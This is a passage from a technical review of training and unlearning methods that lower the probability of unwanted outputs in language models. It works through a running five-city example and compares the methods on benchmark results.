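The last term doesn't depend on the network, so training minimises KL(r‖q). The network can overfit to the fixed pool of samples, and most draws are wasted when p(E) is high.

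Karachi never appears in the filtered data, so the gradient that lowers its logit shrinks along with its probability. In an idealised softmax with one adjustable logit per answer, the probability becomes roughly inversely proportional to the number of training steps, so each halving, such as from 0.001 to 0.0005, takes about as many steps as all the training before it.

### Distributional policy gradients

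Distributional policy gradients (DPG), the training method of both Khalifa and colleagues and GUARD, minimise the same forward KL with fresh samples from the network being trained. DPG weights each sample by the ratio of its target probability to its current one:

−∇KL(r‖q) = E_q[(r(y)/q(y)) ∇log q(y)].

DPG works with the probabilities of whole texts, unlike methods that set a target for every next token. Computing r(y) also requires the acceptance rate, which has to be estimated from samples during training.

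Suppose the network has stopped saying Karachi but has given all of Karachi's probability to Lahore, which now has 0.80 instead of its renormalised 0.50. The weight is 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 for Lahore and 2.5 for each of Islamabad, Multan and Quetta, whose probabilities haven't changed. Subtracting the average weight of 1 leaves −0.375 and 1.5, so the update lowers Lahore and raises the others. Plain reinforcement learning would give all four cities a reward of 1, so subtracting the average would leave 0 for each, and the update wouldn't correct the imbalance.

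Go and colleagues extended the method to every f-divergence. For a divergence Σ r f(q/r), the gradient is

∇D_f(q‖r) = E_q[f′(q(y)/r(y)) ∇log q(y)],

where f′ is the derivative of f. Training can therefore use −f′(q/r) as if it were a reward. The table gives this value for Karachi, for Lahore at 0.80 and for Quetta at 0.02. Adding a constant to a row changes nothing, so the row for reverse KL omits one.

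| Divergence | Karachi | Lahore (too likely) | Quetta (too unlikely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Reverse KL | −∞ | −0.47 | 0.92 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.69 | −0.21 | 0.56 |

Under forward KL, the gap between Lahore and Quetta is three times the gap between Karachi and Lahore, so most of the training signal is about the ratios among permitted answers. Total variation penalises an excluded answer no more than a permitted one that is slightly too common. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, penalises Karachi most but keeps the penalty finite.

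Go and colleagues tested these four divergences on 13 tasks, including required words, gender balance, factual summaries and code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task, but Jensen–Shannon often did well. Training on it often brought the model closer to the target than training on forward KL, even as measured by forward KL. The training process must be part of the reason, since a perfect optimiser of forward KL would get at least as close by that measure. The advantage persisted as they increased the model from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

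### A test on formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues apply the same gradient to α-divergences and call the method α-DPG. Apart from constants, the weight of a permitted answer is (r(y)/q(y))^(1−α). With α = 0.25, the weights in the Lahore example are 0.70 for Lahore and 1.99 for the other cities. With α = 0.999, they are 0.9995 and 1.0009, almost the same as a plain reward of 1. When a sample is much more likely under the target than under the network, low values of α can produce very large weights, so the method caps the weights.

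They tested α-DPG on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks whether each proof is valid. The excluded set contains every answer that fails the check. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with seven billion parameters. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and kept 200 for testing. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over problems, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct.

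Most of the competing methods are forms of reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, draws several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| Training directly for pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 |
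| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 |
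| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

GRPO without a penalty made a single attempt much more likely to succeed, but it lost some proofs that the base model could find, and the base model overtook it by the sixteenth attempt. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. Raising α moves α-DPG from broad coverage to high accuracy, as the theory predicts. α-DPG's lead in coverage over its best rival is small, at 88.5 per cent against 87.5, or two of the 200 test problems. The gap between α = 0.25 and GRPO without a penalty is 15 problems.

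The results support the claim that the choice of divergence affects which permitted answers a model still gives after training. They are weaker evidence about removing harmful outputs. The renormalised distribution would have a pass@1 of 100 per cent on every problem the base model can ever solve, but even the most accurate network produced invalid proofs 27.8 per cent of the time, and the network trained at α = 0.25 did so 38 per cent of the time. Some of these failures come from problems where almost every attempt by the base model was wrong, and few removal requests target outputs that common. The experiment therefore can't show how far training could reduce a harmful output that is already uncommon. Lean's checker is also much more reliable than any classifier of harmful text.

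Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to the checker is more worrying when the aim is to control a model's behaviour. They suggest that checking answers during use, as GUARD does, may help. They also leave open whether the loss of variety comes from the distribution training would eventually reach or from the path it takes. Raising α gradually during training could distinguish the two, but they haven't tried it.

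### Outcomes that samples rarely contain

If a harmful reply has a probability of one in a million, a service that answers a billion questions will produce it about a thousand times, but training that draws 500 samples per step would produce it only about once every 2,000 steps. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called RePULSe.

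With a reward of 0 inside E and 1 outside it, the gradient of the average reward is

−q(E) × E_{q_in}[∇log q(y)],

where q_in is the network's distribution restricted to E and rescaled. The factor q(E) shrinks as training succeeds, which is why progress slows down. RePULSe adds a term without this factor. It works as follows:

1. Define a distribution that favours bad outputs, σ(y) ∝ q(y) exp(−bR(y)), where b sets how strongly. This is a tilt towards low reward, and it changes as the network learns.
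2. Train a second network, the proposal, to imitate σ. This step minimises the mass-covering KL(σ‖proposal), because the proposal should find as many kinds of bad output as possible.
3. Draw samples from the proposal and weight them by σ divided by the proposal's probability, to correct for its errors.
4. Update the main network with ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a term that lowers the log-probability of the weighted samples.

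Zhao and colleagues also considered using q_in itself as σ, but it did worse in limited tests. They suspect this is because q_in provides no guidance when no sample falls below the reward threshold.

In the idealised softmax, the added term would make an excluded probability fall by a roughly constant fraction at each step. But the term has no natural stopping point, and it doesn't preserve the ratios between the remaining probabilities. Starting from the base distribution, a step of size 1 that lowers Karachi's log-probability would raise Lahore's logit by 0.20 and Quetta's by 0.02, changing the ratio of their probabilities from 10 to about 12. The KL penalty in the ordinary part of the update has to counteract this.

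The first experiment used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with the prompt "This man is a" and replies of at most two tokens. A reply was bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Because the replies were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of bad replies exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

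Two larger experiments used 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke bad replies.

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of reward | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad if reward is below | −5 | −7 |
| Test prompts × replies to each | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe draws samples from two networks, so Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates. With the smaller model, RePULSe balanced average performance against bad replies better than the other methods did where such replies were least common. With Llama, it improved the balance more generally. It also appeared to resist an automated attack that searches for a ten-token addition to the prompt, though that test covered only ten prompts and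 counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 replies was bad.

These tests can't confirm that the method works against the one-in-a-million failures that motivated it. The Llama test drew 10,000 replies from each trained network, and a sample of that size would usually contain no such failure. The reward model that guided the training was also used to identify bad replies, so any harmful reply that it scores too highly goes unnoticed in both training and testing.

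Zhao and colleagues also report that training takes longer to settle with weaker KL penalties, and that RePULSe then fell far behind standard methods that had made twice as many passes through the data. The proposal model is also a risk, because it is trained to produce harmful text and someone could steal or leak it.

### Unlearning with group relative policy optimisation

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) uses GRPO to make a model stop talking about a person. The method, PURGE, starts with a list of forbidden terms. To build the list, the model answers questions about the person, GPT-4 extracts names and concepts from the answers, and the researchers check them and keep the 50 most descriptive. During training, an answer receives a reward of 1 if it contains none of these terms and 0 otherwise. PURGE subtracts the group's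 average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set range in a single update. A KL penalty also discourages drift from the reference model.

Zaradoukas and colleagues claim that the probability of forbidden output declines geometrically. If p_t is that probability after t updates, their bound is

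p_T ≤ (1 − ηε)^T p_0,

where η is the step size and ε is the limit on each change, known as the clipping threshold. The proof depends on one inequality, that every update multiplies the probability of every forbidden answer by at most 1 − ηε. They attribute this to the zero reward and the clipping, but don't derive it from them. Clipping restricts how much a probability changes and doesn't guarantee any minimum change. A group in which every answer earns the same reward produces no reward signal either. If forbidden terms appear in 1 per cent of answers, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain none.

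In the idealised softmax, average-reward training makes an excluded probability fall roughly as one over the number of steps. Dividing by the standard deviation of a very large group speeds this up to one over the square of the number of steps, which is still slower than geometric decline. Even if the bound held, it might mean little in practice, because if η is a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and ε is 0.2, the bound takes about 3.5 million updates to halve.

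PURGE periodically makes the current network the new reference for the KL penalty. If each round reached its KL-penalised target exactly, and we ignore the division by the standard deviation, every round would multiply the odds of a forbidden answer by exp(−1/β), so the odds would decline geometrically. With β = 1, the probability of Karachi would fall from 0.60 to 0.356, then 0.169, then 0.069 over three rounds. Actual training stops well short of these targets.

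The paper also gives a more cautious bound, which assumes that a fraction of the original model's behaviour keeps mixing back in. In the long run, this bound guarantees only that the new model produces forbidden terms no more often than the original.

Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, with Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model. The table compares PURGE with rejection tuning, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know, and with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of texts about the person to be forgotten. The first three columns of scores measure how much the model still recalls about that person, so lower is better. The last two measure how well it recalls related facts that it should keep and how fluent its text is.

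| Method | Fill in the blank | Questions | Adversarial prompts | Related questions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.538 | 133.6 |
| Rejection tuning | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.544 | 121.4 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.457 | 133.2 |
| PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.525 | 140.9 |

PURGE preserved related knowledge better than NPO and had the highest fluency of all the methods tested, but it left most of the target knowledge in place. NPO removed more than twice as much on two of the three measures and almost twice as much on the adversarial one. PURGE needed about 13,000 tokens of forget data per person, compared with about 298,000 for NPO. Zaradoukas and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the gap, and acknowledge that a smaller forget set takes more passes to reach the same level of forgetting.

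On TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, PURGE kept the model's usefulness almost unchanged at 0.599. The model's forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁹, compared with about 10⁻²² before unlearning, about 10⁻⁶ for the best method and 1 for the retrained model. By this test, PURGE hardly brought the model any closer to one trained without the data.

The paper also argues that a small KL divergence preserves the model's usefulness. For any score between 0 and 1, the average can change by at most √(KL/2), so a measured divergence of about 0.05 gives a limit of 0.158. This inequality is correct for the divergence between distributions over whole answers to the retained questions, but PURGE defines its penalty token by token. If 0.05 is an average per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a divergence of about 5 nats, and the limit rises to 1.58, which is uninformative because the average score can't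 change by more than 1. If 0.05 applies to whole answers, the same inequality also limits forgetting, because the probability of a forbidden answer could fall by at most 0.158 on average over the questions where that divergence holds.

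## Unlearning specific answers in language models

PURGE rewards or penalises whole answers, but most unlearning methods for language models work on next-token probabilities. The operator supplies texts to forget, and the simplest methods only lower the probability that the model assigns to each token in them. Later methods also set a target probability for every other token in the vocabulary.

### Losses that only lower a probability

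Three losses are common. Below, q(y) is the probability the network currently gives to an unwanted answer y, and p(y) is the answer's base probability. Training minimises the average loss over the forget set.

- gradient ascent, also called negative likelihood: log q(y)
- unlikelihood: −log(1 − q(y))
- negative preference optimisation (NPO): −(2/β) log σ(−β log(q(y)/p(y)))

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and β is a positive number that controls how soon training eases off.

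These formulas depend only on the probability of y. If Karachi's probability falls to 0.10, each loss takes the same value whether the other 0.90 goes to the four remaining cities in their old proportions, to Quetta alone or to a string of punctuation marks. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection against gradient ascent and unlikelihood. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) raise it against gradient ascent and NPO in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*.

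The gradient of each loss is a multiple of ∇log q(y). The table gives that multiple, with β = 1 for NPO, when Karachi's probability is 0.60 and when it has fallen to 0.10.

| Loss | Value at 0.60 | Value at 0.10 | Lowest possible value | Multiple at 0.60 | Multiple at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.51 | −2.30 | −∞ | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| NPO | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |

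For a single answer, all three losses move the idealised softmax along the same path, but at different speeds. As with RePULSe's added term, each step raises the other cities' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The table compares the distribution after many small steps with the information projection, where both give Karachi a probability of 0.10.

| Answer | Projection | Any of the three losses |
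|---|---|---|
| Karachi | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lahore | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Islamabad | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Multan | 0.135 | 0.08 |
| Quetta | 0.045 | 0.02 |

By the time Karachi reaches one in a million, Lahore has more than 99 per cent of the probability.

NPO lets each token's probability fall much further in a short text than in a long one before its updates weaken. With β = 0.1, a common setting, its multiple falls from 1 to 0.2 only when q(y) is about 3.5 billion times smaller than p(y). A one-word answer has to become extremely unlikely to reach that point, while a 100-token passage reaches it when each token's probability drops by about 20 per cent.

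In a real network, the answers share weights, and the freed probability can also go to incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues found that training with gradient ascent or unlikelihood alone made a model produce disfluent text within a few steps. Developers therefore usually add ordinary training on acceptable text or a KL penalty on the retain set. Neither specifies what should replace the unwanted token. Gradient ascent can also outweigh the added term, because log q(y) has no lower limit.

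### Targeted Negative Training

Targeted Negative Training (TNT), the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives the network a complete target at every position in a text. It works as follows:

1. Run the original model on a set of prompts and keep its outputs.
2. Mark the unwanted tokens in those outputs.
3. Pass each output through the original model to get the probability of every possible next token at every position.
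4. At each marked position, set the marked token's probability to zero and renormalise. Leave the probabilities at all other positions unchanged.
5. Train a copy of the model to minimise the divergence from these targets, summed over all positions, with an adjustable weight on the marked ones.

The target is the renormalised next-token distribution, so a network that matched it would reproduce token masking, not the exclusion of whole texts. However, the divergence at each position can be computed without sampling, because one pass through the model gives the whole next-token distribution. Quetta's target probability of 0.05 therefore affects training even if no output contains Quetta.

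Zhang and colleagues tried both forward and reverse KL divergence. To keep reverse KL finite, they added 10⁻⁶ to every target probability and renormalised. With T5's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, this spreads about 3 per cent of the target probability evenly across the whole vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters. One copy summarised news articles, and 21.3 per cent of its summaries named a person, place or other entity that the article didn't mention. They counted these as hallucinations. Another copy replied to online comments, and a classifier found toxic phrases in 8.2 per cent of its replies. The table shows results after each method had cut the unwanted outputs by at least 75 per cent. BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences with the original model's outputs, and the last two columns count obvious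 defects.

| Method | Unwanted outputs (%) | BLEU | Identical outputs (%) | Repeated words | Stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Summaries:* original | 21.3 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent + likelihood | 3.1 | 32.8 | 1.5 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood + likelihood | 3.4 | 50.3 | 8.2 | 127 | 324 |
| TNT, reverse KL + likelihood | 3.7 | 49.2 | 7.3 | 99 | 67 |
| *Replies:* original | 8.2 | 100 | 100 | 16 | 4 |
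| Gradient ascent + likelihood | 1.8 | 13.6 | 2.1 | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood + likelihood | 1.7 | 37.1 | 20.4 | 23 | 1,122 |
| TNT, forward KL | 1.9 | 61.1 | 40.1 | 33 | 3 |
| TNT, reverse and forward KL | 1.0 | 60.2 | 39.6 | 21 | 3 |

On toxic replies, TNT stayed much closer to the original model than the other losses. The result was weaker for summaries, where the only version of TNT that cut hallucinations by 75 per cent used ordinary likelihood training at the unmarked positions instead of the full target. That version was slightly less similar to the original model than unlikelihood was, though it produced fewer defects.

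All these outputs were generated with greedy decoding, so a network that matched its targets exactly would repeat every original output that had no marked token, or about 92 per cent of the replies and 79 per cent of the summaries. The best of the trained models in the table left 40 per cent of the replies and 8 per cent of the summaries unchanged, so they were far from the minimal update.

TNT and the older losses both scored lower when Zhang and colleagues trained on labelled comments written by people instead of the model's own replies. The overall score for the trade-off between similarity and removal fell from 73.9 to 41.9 for TNT and from 32.9 to 7.4 for the older losses.

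With a one-billion-parameter version of PaLM-2, the hallucination rate started at 25.4 per cent. TNT kept the summaries closer to the original than the older losses did until it had removed half of the hallucinations, but removing more with it was difficult. The older losses could remove more than half, and beyond that point their summaries had better similarity scores but many more defects. Zhang and colleagues also warn that TNT can make similar unwanted words more common if nobody has marked them, as renormalising does with "Kurrachee".

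These results date from 2024 and come from small models. Later researchers tested other next-token targets on models with seven or eight billion parameters, but did not include TNT in their main comparisons.

### Changing one logit

In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) build a target distribution for each position in a text to forget. They take the original model's logits, subtract a constant γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next, and apply softmax. They then train the model on this fixed target by minimising cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimising forward KL. They call this self-distillation because the model learns from an edited version of its own predictions.

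Subtracting γ divides the token's odds by exp(γ) and keeps the ratios among all other tokens. The target is therefore always an information projection with q(E) = ε, the version of exclusion that allows a small remainder, where

ε / (1 − ε) = exp(−γ) × p(E) / (1 − p(E)).

In the running example, Karachi's odds are 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. Subtracting ln 6 from its logit divides the odds by six, to 0.25, which is a probability of 0.20. The probabilities of Lahore, Islamabad, Multan and Quetta double to 0.40, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. Every ε between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one γ, so any method that changes one logit and renormalises implicitly sets an ε, even if its designers never mention projection.

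With a constant γ, ε depends on how certain the model was. Subtracting 3 from the logit lowers a probability of 0.60 to 0.07, but it lowers 0.999 only to 0.98. The tokens of a memorised passage often have probabilities close to 1, so a γ that is large enough to suppress an uncertain answer may hardly affect them.

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, fix ε instead of γ. They set the token's target probability to 1/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. This requires a new logit equal to

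log( Σ exp(z_i) / (|V| − 1) ),

with the sum running over all the other tokens. If the five cities were the whole vocabulary, Karachi's target would be 1/5, the same 0.20 as before. With 32,000 tokens it would be about 0.00003, which is close to strict exclusion.

Vasilev and colleagues justify 1/|V| as complete uncertainty, similar to that of an untrained model. But a retrained model would still expect "in" after "she was born". Their method lowers the probability of ordinary words like this one along with the sensitive ones, and they acknowledge that treating all tokens equally is a limitation. Dong and colleagues tried changing only nouns or entity names, which removed memorised text with less damage to the model's writing.

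### Fixed and moving targets

Unilogit recomputes its target from the current network at every step, whereas UNDIAL always uses the original model. Karachi's target stays at ε, but the targets for the other cities keep the ratios that the network currently gives them. In the idealised softmax, the gradient is then a multiple of ∇log q(y) again, so training follows the same path as gradient ascent but stops when Karachi reaches ε. In the five-city example, Lahore ends at 0.48, Islamabad at 0.21, Multan at 0.08 and Quetta at 0.025. A fixed target would lead to 0.40, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04.

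Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this drift does harm. Vasilev and colleagues found that Unilogit performed better with moving targets than with fixed ones on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. They measured the KL divergence between the targets and the retrained model's predictions on 100 samples from the forget set. Unilogit's targets moved closer to the retrained model's predictions during training, while UNDIAL's were further from them than the original model's predictions were, at every γ they tried.

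A target built from the original model alone can sometimes come closer to the retrained model, although they conclude that it cannot. If the retrained model gives the token a lower probability than the original does, a small enough γ always reduces the KL divergence from the retrained model to the target.

When Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed program code in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, they found that a moving target tended to make the network collapse into producing the most frequent token, so they kept their target fixed. Unilogit uses a moving target, and a KL penalty on retained articles may have protected it from this collapse on MUSE-News, though it also worked without the penalty on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people.

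### Benchmark results

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, using 15,000 passages that models of this family had memorised. The first column of scores in the table measures how many three-token sequences the model's continuations share with the memorised text. The second measures similarity to human writing, and the third measures repetition.

| Method and strength | Shared sequences | Similarity to human text | Repetition |
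|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.035 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.163 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.990 |
| NPO, 1 | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.077 |
| NPO, 2 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.138 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.010 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.005 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 0.005 |

NPO and UNDIAL did about equally well when they removed about half of the memorised text. At stronger settings, NPO's writing quality collapsed, while UNDIAL's declined much less. Raising γ from 10 to 30 changed little, as one would expect, since a γ of 10 already gives a target close to the renormalised distribution for most tokens. On MUSE-News, UNDIAL also kept its score on retained knowledge above 0.4 through four successive removal requests, while the other methods' scores fell close to zero.

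When Vasilev and colleagues tested UNDIAL on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using RWKU, the model forgot far less. The scores measure how well the model answers questions about the people it should forget and about related subjects it should remember.

| Method | To forget | To remember |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | 77.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.3 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 19.3 | 60.0 |
| UNDIAL | 56.9 | 73.2 |
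| Unilogit, lower learning rate | 20.4 | 65.7 |
| Unilogit, higher learning rate | 5.8 | 43.2 |

Unilogit removed about as much of the targeted information as NPO and preserved more of the model's other knowledge. Removing a true answer can, however, lead a model to give a false one. When asked which collection of novellas first took Stephen King away from horror, the original model correctly answered "Different Seasons". After unlearning with Unilogit, the model incorrectly named "Four Past Midnight", another of his collections. The NPO model gave a confused reply about Stephen Hawking.

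On MUSE-News, Unilogit was still far from matching the retrained model. It lowered the score on questions about the forgotten articles from 63.3 to 52.4, while the retrained model scored 33.9. It also lowered the score on retained knowledge from 55.0 to 50.9. A competing method that maximises entropy on the forgotten text did slightly worse on both, scoring 54.4 and 50.0. MUSE also tests whether someone can tell that the model trained on the forgotten articles. Unilogit barely changed the score on this test, from −99.8 to −99.75, while the retrained model scores 0.

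### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

PROD, a method from Jiang and colleagues, removes less likely tokens as well as the unwanted one. It first sets the unwanted token's probability to zero and renormalises. It then keeps the remaining tokens in order of probability, most likely first, until their probabilities add up to 0.8, sets all others to zero and renormalises again. The network is then trained to match this distribution by minimising cross-entropy.

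In the running example, the first step gives Lahore 0.50 and Islamabad 0.30, which add up to 0.8. PROD therefore also removes Multan and Quetta, and the target gives Lahore 0.625 and Islamabad 0.375. This is still a renormalised distribution, now excluding Karachi, Multan and Quetta, and its reverse KL from the base rises from 0.916 to 1.139 nats. If the cut came before the removal, it would keep only Karachi and Lahore, and removing Karachi would then leave Lahore with a probability of 1.

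The cut is needed because renormalising raises the probability of tokens that make no sense. The increase is largest for memorised code, where the removed token often had nearly all the probability. One wrong token can also stop a program from running. When Jiang and colleagues varied the threshold, 0.8 worked best, and renormalising without a cut worked worst. But they generated code with greedy decoding, so their tests provide little evidence about the variety that the cut removes.

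The paper tests three tasks on CodeLlama-7B: forgetting 100 copyrighted files, 1,916 examples of insecure code, and outdated functions from 252 software packages. On the copyrighted files, earlier unlearning methods achieved about 90 per cent forgetting by the paper's measure, but reduced the model's general programming ability by more than 60 per cent. To compare methods across training stages, the paper reports how often one method's results beat another's on forgetting or programming ability without being worse on the other.

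| Task | PROD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted code | 0.418 | 0.153 (gradient ascent) |
| Insecure code | 0.704 | 0.245 (NPO) |
| Outdated functions | 0.580 | 0.516 (NPO) |

PROD's lead was large on the first two tasks and small on the third. Jiang and colleagues also gave the models openings of the forgotten files and measured how closely the continuations matched the originals. The similarity was about 0.05 for PROD and above 0.3 for the other methods. They included only models that had kept at least 60 per cent of their programming ability, so a model couldn't score well just because it no longer worked. They didn't compare PROD with UNDIAL or Unilogit, so it remains unclear how much the cut adds to a fixed target.

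### Stopping at a margin

Di Gennaro and colleagues use a limit instead of a full target. Their method, margin self-correction, compares the original token with the k most likely alternatives at each position. It computes the token's share of the probability within this small group and requires the share to be no more than a threshold ρ. This is the same as limiting the margin

m = z_y − log Σ exp(z_v)

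to at most log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where z_y is the original token's logit and the sum covers the k alternatives. They also allow a factor β that scales all the logits, which is 1 here.

The loss at a position falls to zero once the margin is slightly below the limit, so training stops lowering the margin there. A forward KL penalty keeps the model close to the original on the retain set. Training ends when the average share of tokens whose margin exceeds the limit is at most α in a sample of 8 to 16 forget texts, so the operator doesn't have to save many checkpoints and test them afterwards.

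With k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, Karachi passes once it is no more likely than Lahore and Islamabad together. If the other cities kept their ratios, Karachi would pass at a probability of 0.44, when it would still be the most likely answer. Setting ρ below 1/(k + 1) would prevent Karachi from passing while it is still the most likely answer. The limit also doesn't determine how the probability Karachi loses is divided among the alternatives. At the start, the gradient raises Lahore's logit by 0.625 for every 0.375 it adds to Islamabad's, and it doesn't change Multan's or Quetta's.

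Limiting each token's probability to ρ gives a useful guarantee for long passages. If a share 1 − α of a passage's T tokens meet this limit, the model reproduces the whole passage with probability at most ρ^((1−α)T), with the exponent rounded up. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this bound is about 3 in 100 trillion for a 50-token passage, but only 0.5 for a one-token answer. The bound covers exact reproduction but not paraphrases, as Di Gennaro and colleagues note. The stopping rule averages over a sample of texts, so an individual passage may not meet the bound's condition.

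The table shows results for news articles and for the Harry Potter books. The first three columns of scores measure word-for-word recall of the forgotten text, knowledge of its contents, and knowledge of the retained text.

| Method | Recall | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *News:* original | 57.3 | 66.5 | 54.9 | – |
| Retrained | 20.3 | 32.6 | 55.3 | – |
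| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 183 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.3 | 25.3 | 34.4 | 2,518 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 6.3 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 4,063 |
| Margin self-correction | 1.1 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 139 |
| *Books:* original | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 | – |
| Retrained | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 290 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 572 |
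| NPO + KL penalty | 0.0 | 23.3 | 67.7 | 2,570 |
| Margin self-correction | 0.9 | 30.9 | 65.3 | 65 |

Margin self-correction was the fastest method on both the books and the news articles. On the books, it came close to the retrained model in both kinds of knowledge. On the news articles, it lost more than half of the knowledge it was meant to keep, a much larger loss than the "slightly lower" usefulness that Di Gennaro and colleagues describe. On TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, it took 88 seconds, compared with 305 for the next fastest method, and had the highest score for general usefulness, 0.666. In tests of the method on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, larger models kept more of their general usefulness but forgot about the same amount.

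### Answers that retained documents support

The retrained models in these benchmarks still scored about 30 on questions about text they had never seen. A model can guess some answers, and others may appear in the retained text. A method that lowers the score to zero therefore removes more than data deletion requires.

In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning should remove only what the forgotten data adds to the retained data, which they call marginal unlearning. For example, suppose a model has trained on a *Washington Post* article and a *New York Times* article about the same event, and the developer may use only the *Post* article. Under marginal unlearning, the model should lose the phrasing and details found only in the *Times* article, but keep the facts that the *Post* article also reports.

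If a retained document also says that the person was born in Karachi, data deletion gives no reason to exclude Karachi. The right ε would be the probability that a retrained model gives Karachi. If that were 0.30, and the ratios among the other cities stayed the same, subtracting ln 3.5 from Karachi's logit would produce the retrained model's distribution. But the operator usually doesn't know the retrained model's probabilities. The objection doesn't apply to a request for output exclusion.

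Xu and colleagues try to avoid the need for a retrained model by comparing the network's predictions on two sets of text. Let p_r be its average next-token distribution on a batch of retained texts, p_u the same average on texts to forget, and a the retained texts' share of the combined batch. The combined average is

p_d = a p_r + (1 − a) p_u.

Training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_d and p_r, plus a KL penalty that keeps predictions on the retained texts close to the original model's. If the model predicts Karachi with equal probability on both sets, the divergence is zero and the model keeps predicting it. If only the texts to forget lead the model to predict Karachi, the divergence is positive and training reduces the difference.

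Averaging predictions over a batch can hide the facts that someone wants to remove. Suppose the texts to forget say that Amna was born in Karachi and Bilal in Lahore, while the retained texts say that Farah was born in Lahore and Danish in Karachi. If the model gives each correct city a probability of 1, the average prediction for each set of texts is 0.5 for each city. The divergence at that position is then zero, even though no retained text gives Amna's or Bilal's birthplace. Xu and colleagues also propose averaging over all positions in a text, which makes training more stable but discards even more information about individual facts.

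The paper supports this with sentence completions from Llama-3.2-1B. After marginal unlearning, the completions differed from the original text but made sense, whereas after full removal the model struggled to write coherently. The paper also reports that its method forgot reliably and preserved general performance better than existing methods on several benchmarks.

Their theoretical guarantee concerns tests that detect training data by how confidently a model predicts it. For one text to forget and one retained text, it limits the difference between two scores for the text to forget. One score uses the model's predictions with that text as context, and the other uses its predictions with the retained text as context. If I is the divergence averaged over positions, the average difference in log-probability per token is at most

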